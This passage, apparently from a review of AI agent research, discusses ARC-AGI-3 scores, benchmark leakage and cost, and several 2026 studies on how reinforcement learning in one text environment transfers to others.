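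Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent. Part of the gain came from rerunning, with more reasoning effort, any game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result.

Much smaller systems can work in a similar way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card. The agent tests guesses about the rules with short runs of actions, and saves confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts to files. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours. The model was not trained on the test games, although for the last part of the run Frieder switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning on recordings from the same kind of agent.

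### Public games, hidden games and cost

High scores on the 25 public games are weak evidence of how well a system will play new ones. The foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent on the public games and 7.78 per cent on the semi-private ones.

The semi-private scores are much better evidence, with two reservations. The foundation acknowledges a small risk of leaks, because it has to send the games to the companies' servers. A company could also generate many similar games and train on them. The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle given as bare numbers, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own colour for each number, although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours or the benchmark's name.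 If the same has happened with ARC-AGI-3, the hidden games are new environments in a familiar suite.

The offline competition rules out leaks of this kind, and the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent according to Faisal. But the competitors built their agents specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The general models were tested on less closely guarded games, which could in principle have leaked.

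GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most people, but its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished, which comes to roughly $20 a game.

### Training in one text environment and testing in others

The ARC-AGI-3 results come from finished commercial models, so they can't show which part of the training made the models good at unfamiliar games. Two studies from early 2026 examined this with small open models, by training a model with reinforcement learning in one text environment and then testing it in others. In a simulated shop, for example, the model reads a page as text and types its next action.

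In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five such environments. WebShop is an online shop, SearchQA has questions that require a search engine, TextCraft involves crafting Minecraft items, ALFWorld has household tasks, and BabyAI is the grid world from REGENT's training data. The table shows the average score, in per cent, of a model with 7 billion parameters. Each row is a separate training run.

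| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training in one environment raised scores in that environment by 41 points on average, and in the other environments by 3.4 points. A model with 3 billion parameters gained 3.3 points in the other environments. Across the table's 20 pairs of different training and test environments, scores rose in 15 and fell in five.

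The largest changes have fairly specific causes. After training in SearchQA, the model searched WebShop for the key details of a product, whereas the untrained model pasted the entire request into the search box. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and a model trained there came to rely on the list. That model's score fell by almost two thirds on WebShop, which has no such list. ALFWorld was hard to transfer to, probably because it returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, which gives the model little to learn from.

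Xi and colleagues also trained models in one environment after another. A model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft still scored 86.3 per cent on WebShop, almost the same as before. By comparison, Shen and colleagues' world model kept only about a third of its old performance after ordinary fine-tuning.

The other study, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), found mostly losses. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, or the simulated science laboratory SciWorld. In the main comparison, all 12 scores in other environments fell. The last column averages those changes, in percentage points.

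| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per episode | Gain in the same environment | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the best training environments provide a lot of information in each observation and require long plans. Realism mattered less. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, but a model trained on Sokoban's abstract grid scored 13.0 per cent in SciWorld, while one trained in ALFWorld scored 10.0 per cent.

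This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from four environments, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The step counts are also close, partly because every failed episode counts as 50 steps. ALFWorld has both the largest gain and the largest loss, so a simpler explanation could be that the model forgets more when it learns more. Liu and colleagues tested this by training longer in Sokoban, until the gain there exceeded ALFWorld's, and the model still lost less performance in other environments than it did after training in ALFWorld.

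They also tested the effect of richer observations directly, by adding irrelevant text to half the training episodes, such as a remark that the wall is blue. This is a form of domain randomisation for text. The added text raised the total score in the other environments by a relative 6 to 33 per cent, but eight of the nine scores stayed below their levels before any reinforcement learning, so it mostly reduced the loss caused by training.

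The two studies' results differ even where they tested the same environments. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' model from 28.6 to 34.3 per cent, but lowered that of Liu and colleagues' model from 38.3 to 30.5 per cent. The models' earlier training may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' model had already been trained in WebShop and on recordings from three of the four environments, so it had more to forget. Xi and colleagues' model had no such preparation, and some of its gains may reflect general skills, such as giving valid commands and stopping when the task is done. The models and training methods also differed, so the cause remains uncertain.

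### Training a model to explore

In both studies, the model learned to solve one task at a time. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi et al., 2026) instead trained a model to investigate an environment over several tasks. After each task, the model writes a short note about the environment, which it can read during the next task. The reward for a note depends mostly on how well the model does on later tasks.

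One of their training environments, FrozenLake-Obscure, is a grid with holes to avoid. The four buttons are labelled A to D, and each new environment assigns them to the four directions at random, which gives 24 possible arrangements. Unlike in Game-TARS, the prompt doesn't include what each button does, so the model has to find out by pressing them.

After training, the success rate of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 18 to 45 per cent on the first task and from 28 to 76 per cent on the fourth. Success on the first task is limited because a player next to three holes who doesn't know the buttons has a three in four chance of falling into one on the first move.

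Training in FrozenLake-Obscure alone also improved the model in two other environments, a game about combining elements and a simulated computer terminal. Chen and colleagues are cautious about the terminal result. The model did no better on later terminal tasks than on earlier ones, so the notes from earlier tasks can't explain the improvement.

### How new is this suite?

In the terms used for the quadrotor, a new ARC-AGI-3 game changes the appearance, layout, goal and dynamics. That is more than a new Procgen maze changes and about as much as a new Atari game does. The models had no demonstrations of the hidden games and no training on them, whereas Lee and colleagues' decision transformer needed hours of recorded play for each new Atari game. These are the strongest results so far for working out unknown rules and goals.

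The interface is much easier than in most new suites. Every game uses the same grid, which a language model can read as text, and the same few actions. The actions may do different things in each game, but the agent can try them one at a time and watch the result. The game advances only when the agent acts, so a language model can reason at length before every move, which it couldn't do while flying a real quadrotor.

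It could instead write a program that does the flying, as the Gemini agents did for Minecraft. Chen and colleagues tested something similar on a very small scale. Their model had to steer a noisy one-dimensional system with unknown parameters to a target. It proposed a control rule, received the resulting path, and used that path to improve the rule for the next task. A model with 27 billion parameters learned to do this about as well as the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max, but the smaller model had trained on other systems of the same kind.
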